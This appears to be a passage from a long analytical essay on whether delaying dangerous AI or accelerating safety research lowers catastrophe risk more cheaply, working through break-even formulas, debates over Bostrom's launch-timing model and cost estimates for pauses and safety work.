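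### How competitors change the answer

When labs compete, better safety research lowers the risk by less than it otherwise would. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how fast to go. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and no lab changed speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. A safety breakthrough could therefore bring forward the danger date as well as the solution date.

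If safety research has only three quarters of its fitted productivity, all three labs race as fast as they can, because slowing down would protect a lab too little to justify falling behind the others. The risk then rises to 89 percent.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that restrains itself while a foreign rival six months behind keeps racing. In this case, a ceiling on monthly hazard, or a rule that only older models may help with AI research, lowers the leader's own risk but raises the risk for the world. This is because both rules slow the leader late, when the rival can catch up and its systems are highly capable but less well protected.

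An early pause reduces the global risk even if the rival doesn't pause. The risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both do. But the rival overtakes the leader after about 12 months, so a longer pause needs an agreement. A two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk if the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches TED-AI, but a 79 percent risk if the second country's development stays dangerous until it also reaches TED-AI.

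## Subtracting the benefits that delay postpones

Delaying dangerous AI also delays the good that AI would do, while speeding up safety research does not. The largest benefit may be medical. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to develop cures and rejuvenation therapies that could prevent most of these deaths. A year's delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for them.

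### A break-even rule for people now alive

Suppose that only people now alive count, that a share q of them dies each year, and that successful AI would stop those deaths. Let s be the chance that AI goes well without a delay, and Δ the amount by which a year's delay raises that chance. Without the delay, a randomly chosen person lives to enjoy successful AI with probability s. With the delay, that person has to survive the extra year first, so the probability is (1 − q)(s + Δ). The delay is better if

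$$(1-q)(s+\Delta) > s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta > \frac{q\,s}{1-q} \approx q\,s$$

The rule includes the chance of success because people die from waiting only in futures where AI would have gone well without the delay. If AI would have killed everyone at the danger date, nobody loses a cure by waiting.

In the running example, where the expected gap and its standard deviation are both three years, the chance of success is 15.9 percent. To be worthwhile, a year's delay therefore has to cut the risk by 0.0075 × 15.9, or about 0.12 percentage points. It cuts the risk by 9.4 points, almost 80 times as much. In a world of 8.25 billion people, if a catastrophe kills everyone, the delay saves about 770 million lives on average and loses about 16 million.

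A year of safety acceleration would save the same 770 million lives without the deaths that delay causes. Subtracting those deaths lowers the value of the delay from 9.4 points to 9.2. In this example, the forgone benefits make a year of delay only about 2 percent less valuable than a year of acceleration, far less than the effect of a moderate dependence share.

The rule slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because people also get an extra year of ordinary life before any catastrophe. If they could expect to live 1,400 years after a success, as Bostrom assumes, counting that extra year would lower the required cut from 0.12 to about 0.05 percentage points.

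### When a delay buys too little safety

The verdict can reverse when a year of delay adds little safety. Here are some cases from earlier, including two estimates that people made before 2025:

| Case | Chance of success without delay | Cut needed (points) | Cut from one year (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 15.9% | 0.12 | 9.4 |
| Running example with a dependence share of 0.99 | 15.9% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
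| Solution expected seven years early, standard deviation three years | 99.0% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster who put the risk at about 50% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Simulation from the 2022 survey | Up to 93% | Up to 0.70 | 0.1 |

Both real estimates fall short, the forecaster's only narrowly, though both may understate what a deliberate delay would achieve. Someone who accepts these estimates and cares only about people now alive should oppose a general delay. People who agree about ethics can therefore disagree about delay, because one expects a year of it to reduce the risk by several percentage points and the other expects a tenth of a point.

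The value of q is uncertain too. It would be close to zero if only a few people could afford the treatments, and one reader of Bostrom's paper points out that the benefits might go to 3,000 billionaires. A long wait between the arrival of superintelligence and its cures would not change the rule much. Even if the cures took ten years, delaying superintelligence by a year would still delay each cure by a year.

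Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it could make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now. Most people alive today could expect to live that long, and their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as in a wait of less than ten years today. Another reader complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would greatly change his conclusions. A pause that let companies keep using their existing AIs for medical research would make such a breakthrough more likely.

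People also differ in how much they lose by waiting. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, or roughly 0.2 percent a year, while someone who is gravely ill may die within a year. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should also favour an earlier launch.

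A delay that ended as soon as researchers solved alignment would avoid some of these losses. Under a fixed one-year delay, people wait the full year for the benefits even in futures where researchers would have solved alignment in time without it.

### Binder's rule for humanity as a whole

Damon Binder's 2021 rule has the same form but counts the survival of humanity instead of individual lives. In Binder's model, superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so waiting means more time without that protection. Let λ be the yearly chance that one of these other dangers destroys humanity. The best time to launch is when

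$$\frac{\Delta}{s} = \lambda$$

where Δ is now the increase in the chance of success from one more year of work. Before that point the chance of success is rising faster than the background danger accumulates, so waiting helps.

If the background risk is λ a year and safety work removes a share r of the remaining AI risk each year, the greatest AI risk worth taking is about λ/(λ + r). With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent yearly reduction in AI risk, the limit is about 1 percent. An individual or a government usually faces more danger than humanity as a whole. A government that thought it had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year would launch at an AI risk of up to about 9 percent.

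Speeding up safety research doesn't postpone AI's benefits, but this difference means that it could backfire by leading a government to launch too early. Suppose a new technique lowers the risk from 12 to 5 percent. The government that was holding back at 12 percent would now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent. Without the technique, other countries might have had time to persuade that government to wait.

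### Bostrom's model of a single launch

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, it would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

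$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x < 97\%$$

In the general version, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and did not improve its quality, the limit would be 33 percent.

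A commenter objected that, by the same calculation, killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would be just as good. Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, not an acceptable level of risk. The calculation leaves out fairness and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. The threshold also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but few people who want a delay want it to last forever.

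The more useful version lets people choose when to launch. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant share g each year, without the burst of progress that Bostrom adds to his multiphase model. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately if that is negative. Some of the resulting waits are:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
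| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research is fairly slow. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is extremely slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

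In this model, setting the derivative of life expectancy to zero shows that people should launch when another year of delay would cut the risk by only m₀(1 − p) − m₁, where p is the current risk. This is the earlier break-even rule with a small allowance for the extra year of ordinary life.

However, Bostrom's death rate greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes a constant rate, which has to be 2.5 percent a year to give a life expectancy of 40 years. That is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75 percent. At 2.5 percent, about 22 percent of people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 7 percent at today's rate. The higher rate makes sense for delays of several decades, because people now alive will grow old.

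The error matters most in the middle of the table. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months, which lowers the risk at launch to about 19 percent. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the same formula gives a wait of 11.4 years, which lowers it to 6 percent. If the death rate rose to 1 percent by launch, the wait would be 8.6 years. When the initial risk is 5 percent, launching immediately is best at any of these rates. So when the risk is substantial, even someone who cares only about people now alive and accepts the rest of the model has good reason to wait much longer than the time given in Bostrom's table.

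Bostrom also varies how much people value later years and better years. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the best waits in years are:

| Risk removed each year | All years count equally | Later years discounted by 3% a year | Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | The same, with mild risk aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 29.1 | None | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
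| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the years that a failed launch would destroy start now. But if life after a launch would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the wait only up to a point, because it also gives people a stronger reason to make sure they reach that life. Suppose again that people discount the future by 3 percent a year and that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's equations, they should then wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good life after the launch would be.

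### Why risk aversion matters more for money than for lives

A delay also postpones economic growth, which causes losses like those of the customers in Gan's model. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by the economist Chad Jones about how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces death rates, society should tolerate much more total risk.

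An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income, and AI would permanently make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, people should accept up to a 28 percent risk of extinction to get it. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should accept at most 13 percent. Becoming a hundred times richer would raise the 28 percent limit to 43 percent, but the 13 percent limit only to 14 percent.

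Someone who is risk-averse about money will accept only limited danger in exchange for even unlimited wealth. Longer lives are different because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion lengthens most waits, but by no more than about two years in most of the cases where his model already favours waiting. For people alive today, the case against delay therefore depends mostly on medical gains. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life should accept a delay in return for a much smaller reduction in risk.

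### Counting future generations

The case for delay is much stronger if people who do not yet exist also count. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, because a delay makes the future start slightly later, while an existential catastrophe destroys all of it.

Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as 100 million lives. A year's delay loses at most 62 million lives, so on that view even a cut of less than a millionth of a point would justify it. A 50-year delay would need a cut of only about 0.00003 percentage points.

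In practice, Binder's rule is stricter. If the other dangers add up to a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the chance that one of them causes extinction during a 50-year wait is almost 5 percent. People who care about future generations should therefore worry more about these dangers than about the deaths that occur during a delay.

One critic of delay argues that its supporters in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, rely on a hidden preference for the human species. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, AIs that killed or disempowered everyone could go on to build a civilisation, perhaps full of beings whose lives matter just as much as ours. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all minds would then have no obvious reason to prefer the human future, and the main harm of an AI takeover would be to the people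 alive at the time.

For those people, the critic argues, delay can easily leave them worse off. Suppose AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower the risk by one percentage point, but about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the population, would die while waiting. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lose more lives than it saved.

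The main reply was that nobody has shown an AI civilisation to be as valuable as a human one. We don't know whether AIs will be conscious or have preferences that matter morally. Future humans will share many of our genes and much of our culture, so they are more likely than AIs to care about what we care about. The critic answered that AIs will learn from human data, and that an AI civilisation could be better than ours as well as worse.

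The argument from future generations does need some reason to prefer a human future, as the critic says, but not a strong one. If an AI-run future would be worth half as much on average, a catastrophe would destroy half as much value, so the cut in risk needed to justify a delay would only double, from less than a millionth of a point to less than two millionths. The argument fails only if an AI-run future would be almost exactly as good as a human one, or better.

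The calculation for people now alive doesn't depend on the value of AI minds. The person defending delay had offered 2 percent only as a lower bound on the risk, and expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. At one point a year, a ten-year pause would gain ten points and lose about eight. Most of this part of the dispute is therefore about how much each year of a pause reduces the risk.

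### Whether to count only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper sets future generations aside, which surprised people who knew his earlier work. Häggström accepts that the paper is open about this but thinks the choice gives Bostrom an excuse, because he could answer criticism of its reckless conclusions by saying that they follow from an assumption he doesn't necessarily share. Häggström also objects that the analysis measures wellbeing and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. At a minimum, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

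Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one, so its implications are worth working out separately. On consent, he compares the analysis to advice for a patient considering risky surgery, where the patient decides but somebody still has to work out the risks. He adds that voters and governments put little weight on people who might exist thousands of years from now.

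One critic replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. Another commenter defended Bostrom by citing a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it plainly. Most people probably do care far more about those now alive, as Bostrom says, but his analysis gives future people no weight at all, and even a small weight changes the answer.

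A reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested. The surgery comparison also doesn't hold here, because a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed launch would also kill everyone who refused to take the risk.

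### How much risk to accept to avoid a year's wait

People who discuss delay sometimes skip these calculations and ask how much existential risk they would accept to get advanced AI a year sooner. In a 2025 exchange, one participant suggested 0.1 percent. Another called that very aggressive, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01 percent and that no government would knowingly choose 0.1 percent.

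The two participants were partly answering different questions. The first imagined a world where the US government was already delaying AI for many years to make it safe. In that world, there was about a 1 percent chance each year that a war or some other shock would put AI development in less careful hands. That danger accounted for much of the 0.1 percent, and it plays the same role as the background risk in Binder's rule. Without it, the first participant would accept only about 0.002 percent, which is stricter than the other participant's guess.

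Others in 2025 discussed a much higher threshold, under which people should slow AI down only if each year of delay removes more than one percentage point of extinction risk. That is even more demanding than the break-even rule for people now alive, which never requires more than about 0.75 points. A critic pointed out that accepting a 1 percent risk every year for a century would probably cause humanity's extinction, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 63 percent. The reply was that humanity won't face this choice every year, because few other technologies offer such large benefits at such a risk. This is right if there is only one launch, but the risks do add up if each new generation of AI brings a new one, as it does in the view of people who want safety standards at every level of capability.

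The participant who made that reply also thought that even the one-point standard would justify delaying vastly superhuman AI for about ten years, but put the chance that the world would respond on the scale it justifies at only about 7 percent. Someone who expects a year of delay to remove several points of risk, as in the running example, does not have to choose a standard, because the delay meets all of them. The choice matters for someone who expects a year to remove a third of a point, because that delay fails the one-point standard but removes more than three times as much risk as the 0.1 percent standard requires.

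## Comparing the cost of a year of delay with the cost of a year of safety acceleration

Delaying dangerous AI and speeding up safety research can lower the risk by the same amount at very different costs. To compare them, a funder needs to know how much it costs to make the danger date one year later and how much it costs to make the solution date one year earlier.

### The price of one year

If a campaign costs X and raises the chance of a net delay of d years by P, the average cost of closing the gap by one year is

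$$\text{cost of a year of delay} = \frac{X}{P\,d\,(1-k)}$$

where k is the dependence share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $100 million campaign adds five percentage points to the chance of a law that delays dangerous AI by a year, and that k is 0.3. Each year gained then costs 100/(0.05 × 1 × 0.7) million dollars, or about $2.9 billion.

P is how much the campaign raises the chance that the law passes, not the chance itself. If the campaign raises that chance from 20 to 25 percent, P is 5 percentage points, and an advocate who used 25 percent instead would underestimate the cost of a year of delay by a factor of five.

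The formula treats a 1 percent chance of a ten-year delay as equal to a 10 percent chance of a one-year delay. This is nearly right in the running example, where the expected gap and its standard deviation are both three years. There, the chance of a ten-year delay lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, and the chance of a one-year delay lowers it by 0.9. If the standard deviation is only one year, the chance of a ten-year delay lowers the risk almost five times as much as the chance of a one-year delay (1.0 points against 0.2), because a single year would probably not be enough to close the gap.

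For safety acceleration, the cost of a year is the spending divided by the years it takes off the solution date. In the earlier invented field, 1,000 researchers need six years to solve alignment. Suppose each extra researcher costs $400,000 a year, also an invented figure. The price depends on whether speed rises in proportion to staff or only with the square root of their number:

| Years gained | Total cost, speed proportional to staff | Total cost, square-root rule | Cost of the latest year, square-root rule |
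| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2 | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Under the square-root rule, a funder who has already paid for two years of safety acceleration should compare the cost of a year of delay with the $1.6 billion cost of the third year of acceleration, not with the $1.2 billion average.

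The campaign costs $2.9 billion a year, more than any year in the table. But if serial work limits the gain from extra staff to six months, as in the earlier example with a five-and-a-half-year chain, the campaign may be the only way to gain a full year.

### One person's choice between research and advocacy

People choosing a career face the same comparison. In 2022, three people in the AI safety field argued that more of their colleagues should work on delaying AI. They guessed that about 80 percent of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and thought the split between alignment and delay should be even. One of their main reasons was that a person who delays AI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work.

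A commenter turned this into a rule. Someone who does an average amount of alignment research for the n years before dangerous AI arrives contributes n researcher-years. If that person could instead delay AI by m years, and p people work on alignment, the field gains mp researcher-years. Buying time is better if

$$m\,p > n$$

If there are 300 alignment researchers, a rough estimate used in 2022, and ten years left, the person has to delay AI by more than 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days.

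The rule leaves out the dependence share. If k is 0.5, the person has to cause a delay of 24 days. The rule also assumes that one more researcher adds as much as the average researcher. Under the square-root rule, an extra researcher adds only half as much, which brings the required delay back down to 12 days.

Other things besides delay also multiply everyone's work. A software tool that makes 300 researchers a third of a percent more productive adds as much as one more researcher. So the argument is a reason to prefer work that helps the whole field, including work on delay.

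Another commenter thought that if 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities and 300 were working on alignment, buying time would be about 100 times less efficient than alignment research. A person would need to be 100 times better at buying time to justify switching to it. One reply counted only the people at the frontier of each field, perhaps 3,000 and 30, which leaves the ratio the same. Another reply was that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out, because it makes both kinds of work less likely to succeed.

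The number of capabilities researchers doesn't affect how long the delay must be, but it does affect how hard the delay is to achieve. Twelve days is a 300th of ten years, and slowing a field of 30,000 people by a 300th means removing the work of 100 of them for the whole decade. The ratio of 100 is therefore about right for someone who slows AI by persuading researchers to quit one at a time. It is a poor guide to laws and company policies, because a few decisions can bind thousands of people.

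In a follow-up discussion, a sceptic estimated that 80 percent of the value of buying time comes from working out which people have to make which decisions, and then contacting them. The sceptic compared general outreach to spending a week making slow software 0.3 percent faster without first finding out which part is slow. One of the proposal's supporters answered that OpenAI seemed to have only about a hundred employees, so good arguments would spread to its leaders. This reply is weaker now that the leading companies are far larger.

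Persuading a capabilities researcher to move to alignment both delays dangerous AI and speeds up alignment research. If researchers are equally productive, about 99 percent of the benefit comes from the faster alignment research, because one person is a much larger share of the 300 alignment researchers in 2022 than of the 30,000 capabilities researchers.

Those headcounts were rough guesses even then, and they are too unreliable to base a decision on in 2026. Counting people has also become less informative as AI does more of the research. In July 2026, safety work used 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power, so other research used about 16 times as much, not 100 times. The ratio is probably higher at companies that care less about safety. Capabilities researchers may also be easier to persuade than they were. More than 1,300 AI company employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*,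 over four times as many people as the commenters thought were working on alignment anywhere.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, makes a similar case for delay but expects far less time to be left. Jurkovic thinks that, without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028, and that nontechnical people in AI safety should therefore try to bring about a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. They would lobby either AI companies or California's state government, and also the federal government if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach occurs in the next six months. Jurkovic thinks many technical people would do best to develop ways of measuring AI progress and computing use, which a pause would need, while some continue to work on alignment.

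With one year left and 300 researchers, the commenter's rule requires a delay of only 1.2 days, but the person has only one year to cause it, so the required delay is still a 300th of the remaining time. A short deadline favours delay for other reasons, mainly that new researchers take time to train and long serial projects won't finish in time.

### When attempts to delay AI backfire

Some critics of the 2022 proposal worried less about the cost of delay than that people trying to buy time would make things worse. One considered buying time a leading option for their own work, yet expected most people who followed the advice to do harm, because advocacy tempts people to exaggerate or lie for political power, which drives away colleagues with high integrity and confuses what people mean by alignment. Another suspected that anyone a single post could persuade to switch from technical research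 was probably a bad fit for the job.

Critics cited Elon Musk as an example of how warning people about AI can backfire. He was one of the first famous people whom AI safety advocates convinced of the danger, and he then helped found OpenAI, which became one of the leaders in the race to build powerful AI. Some people think this did more harm than all the other efforts to spread the word did good. Governments could react the same way and try to build powerful AI before their rivals.

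An analyst can account for the risk that a campaign backfires by subtracting the time it is expected to lose. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of delaying dangerous AI by a year and a 5 percent chance of bringing it forward by a year. On average it gains 0.05 years instead of 0.1, so each expected year of delay costs twice as much. If the two chances are equal, the campaign gains no time on average, however much is spent. The same subtraction applies to safety research that makes AI more capable, so the possibility of backfiring doesn't by itself favour research over advocacy.

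### Why announced delays shrink

Funders can make an even larger error by assuming that a pause causes a delay as long as the pause itself. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted it.

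Lifland's estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025). The project estimates a policy's effect by comparing the dates the model predicts for its milestones with and without it. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the project does this for a wide range of assumptions and reports the median difference.

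Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks can set the company back only a few days, because researchers keep working with the models they already have and lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If the new model would make research 5 percent faster, getting it 42 days later sets the company back 42 × 0.05/1.05 = 2 days. At 8 percent, the loss is about 3 days. (These percentages were chosen to match the project's result and do not come from its model.) The net delay would be longer if each new model sped up research more, and shorter if the postponed run benefited from better algorithms developed during the wait.

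It would also be shorter if Anthropic had planned to spend those weeks refining existing models anyway, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects. Another commenter thinks a fake pause is unlikely after such a public statement because an employee would probably expose it.

Waiting periods behave very differently. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait before using each new model for research would delay superintelligence by 37 days:

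| Measure | Announced length | Modelled net delay | Days gained per day announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postponing one pretraining run | At least 42 days | 2 to 3 days | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Waiting before using each new model | 14 days per model | 37 days | 2.6 |
| Waiting before using each new model | 60 days per model | 126 days | 2.1 |

The first row is for dangerous capabilities and the others are for superintelligence, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. Every new model has to wait, but the total delay is less than the sum of the waits because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, more than twice the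 modelled delay.

Both models of waiting periods probably overstate the policy's benefit. Lifland's projection for the 60 to 90-day version assumes that companies apply the wait to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only for models that advance the frontier, and a company could make many smaller improvements without triggering the wait.

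Even a complete pause on improving frontier models would still allow some progress. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It warns that the companies could generate training data to use after the pause, and that engineers would continue to make existing models cheaper to run.

### What the six weeks were worth

Dividing the cost of Anthropic's postponement by six weeks instead of two and a half days makes delay look about 17 times cheaper than it is. At a hypothetical price of $400 million for a year of safety acceleration, two and a half days of acceleration would cost about $2.7 million. If the postponement cost Anthropic more than that, hiring safety researchers would have been a cheaper way to close the gap, assuming Anthropic wanted only delay from the postponement.

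It also wanted better alignment and security, so some of the benefit may come from an earlier solution. If an action costs X, moves the danger date d years later and takes a further a years off the solution date, then

$$\text{cost of a year} = \frac{X}{d\,(1-k) + a}$$

Suppose again that the extra alignment work brings the solution forward by one week, and k is zero. The total gain is nine and a half days instead of two and a half, and the cost per year falls by almost three quarters. Crediting the postponement with only two and a half days would miss most of its value in this case, but crediting it with six weeks would still overstate that value more than fourfold.

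The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the effect on other companies. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy responsible practices partly because they want to recruit the same people. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. If one postponement led several companies to adopt waiting periods, the net delay could be weeks or months. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about an agreement.

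### Who pays for a delay

A funder who campaigns for a delay may pay only a small part of its total cost. If a $100 million campaign produces a law that delays AI, the rest of the cost falls on AI companies, their customers and people waiting for cures. A philanthropist who hires more safety researchers pays nearly the full cost of the acceleration. Comparing only what the funder spends therefore makes delay look cheaper than it is for society. Someone with a fixed budget still needs the funder's cost to decide what the money can achieve, but should use the cost to society to decide whether the policy is a good idea.

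*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a delay that might cost society fairly little. Companies would log and classify everything their chips do, and an independent auditor would check the results. A cap would limit the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

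In one example with a slightly looser cap, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power. The share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. The company sells more of its existing AI while it develops the next one more slowly, so customers benefit at first but lose out later. The policy also speeds up safety research while delaying dangerous AI, since safety researchers get almost three times as much computing power.

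The one-year estimate is plausible. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes AI research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, cutting capability research's share of computing power from 64 to 15 percent would slow it to a little under half speed. This would gain a year if the intelligence explosion would otherwise come about 11 months after the cap begins, a timeline that fits the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. But the calculation is crude, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in the details of their proposal. They also think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

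Delay could also cause the United States to fall behind China. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. If a leading American company has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, it could match the counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of its own, as long as their models were equally good. Keeping that advantage would require export controls and good security.

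Parrack also argues that pacing might slow the United States only a little or not at all. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. In a deadline model, however, a policy that doesn't slow AI development gives safety research no extra time. Avoiding accidents is a good reason to adopt such a policy, but a funder who expects avoided accidents to offset the slowdown from pacing can't also count on a year of delay.

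Extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Gan finds that which source is better for society depends on how valuable AI services will be after the takeoff period, because taking computing power from capability research makes customers wait longer for those services. If the services are valuable enough, society loses less when all the extra computing power comes from customers. Otherwise, it is better to take some from capability research as well.

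In Gan's main case, taking the resources for extra safety research only from customers does almost as well as taking them from a mixture of sources. The same is true if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, in which case the extra research lowers it to 14 percent. This is some evidence that society can give up as little for acceleration as for delay, but it depends on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is.

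### Which costs anyone has published

Nobody can yet work out the cost of a year of delay or a year of safety acceleration from published figures. Modellers have estimated how much time pauses and waiting periods would gain, but there seem to be no published estimates of their cost. Anthropic doesn't appear to have put a price on its six weeks. For safety research, the missing figure is the time gained. Anthropic's experiment with nine AI agents cost about $18,000, but nobody has converted its results into days off the solution date. For policy campaigns, both the cost of a year and the chance of success seem to be missing.

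One estimate in circulation values a day of delay at $500 million. It starts from charities that save a life for about $10,000, or roughly 50 cents per day of life. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, delaying it by a day gives people an expected total of about a billion extra days of life, worth $500 million at that rate. A reader pointed out that no existing project can turn $500 million into a day of delay. The reader thought that projects that could gain a day for much less probably exist, but that they could not absorb that much money. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that delay would postpone.

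A funder without real prices can still calculate how effective a campaign would have to be. At the invented price of $400 million for a year of safety acceleration, $1 million buys about 0.9 days. A $1 million campaign for a law that would delay dangerous AI by three months breaks even if it raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. If k is 0.5, the campaign must raise it by two points. If k is zero and the first year of acceleration costs $880 million, as it does under the square-root rule, half a point is enough. Nobody can measure such small changes in a law's chances, so two careful funders could agree on every other number and still choose differently.

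## One comparison worked from start to finish

Suppose a funder can pay either for a campaign that would get developers to announce a one-year delay, or for a safety research programme that would bring the solution forward by half a year. All of the funder's numbers are invented except the death rate:

| Input | Value | Section that explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gap | 3 years | Putting uncertainty on both dates |
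| Standard deviation of the gap, correlation included | 3 years | When the two dates move together |
| Deployment lag | 0.5 years | Allowing for the lag between finding a solution and using it |
| Announced delay | 1 year | Comparing the cost of a year of delay with the cost of a year of safety acceleration |
| Share of the delay that lasts | 60% | The same |
| Dependence share, k | 0.3 | When the two dates move together |
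| Safety acceleration | 0.5 years | When a year of delay is worth a year of safety acceleration |
| Share of people who die each year | 0.75% | Subtracting the benefits that delay postpones |

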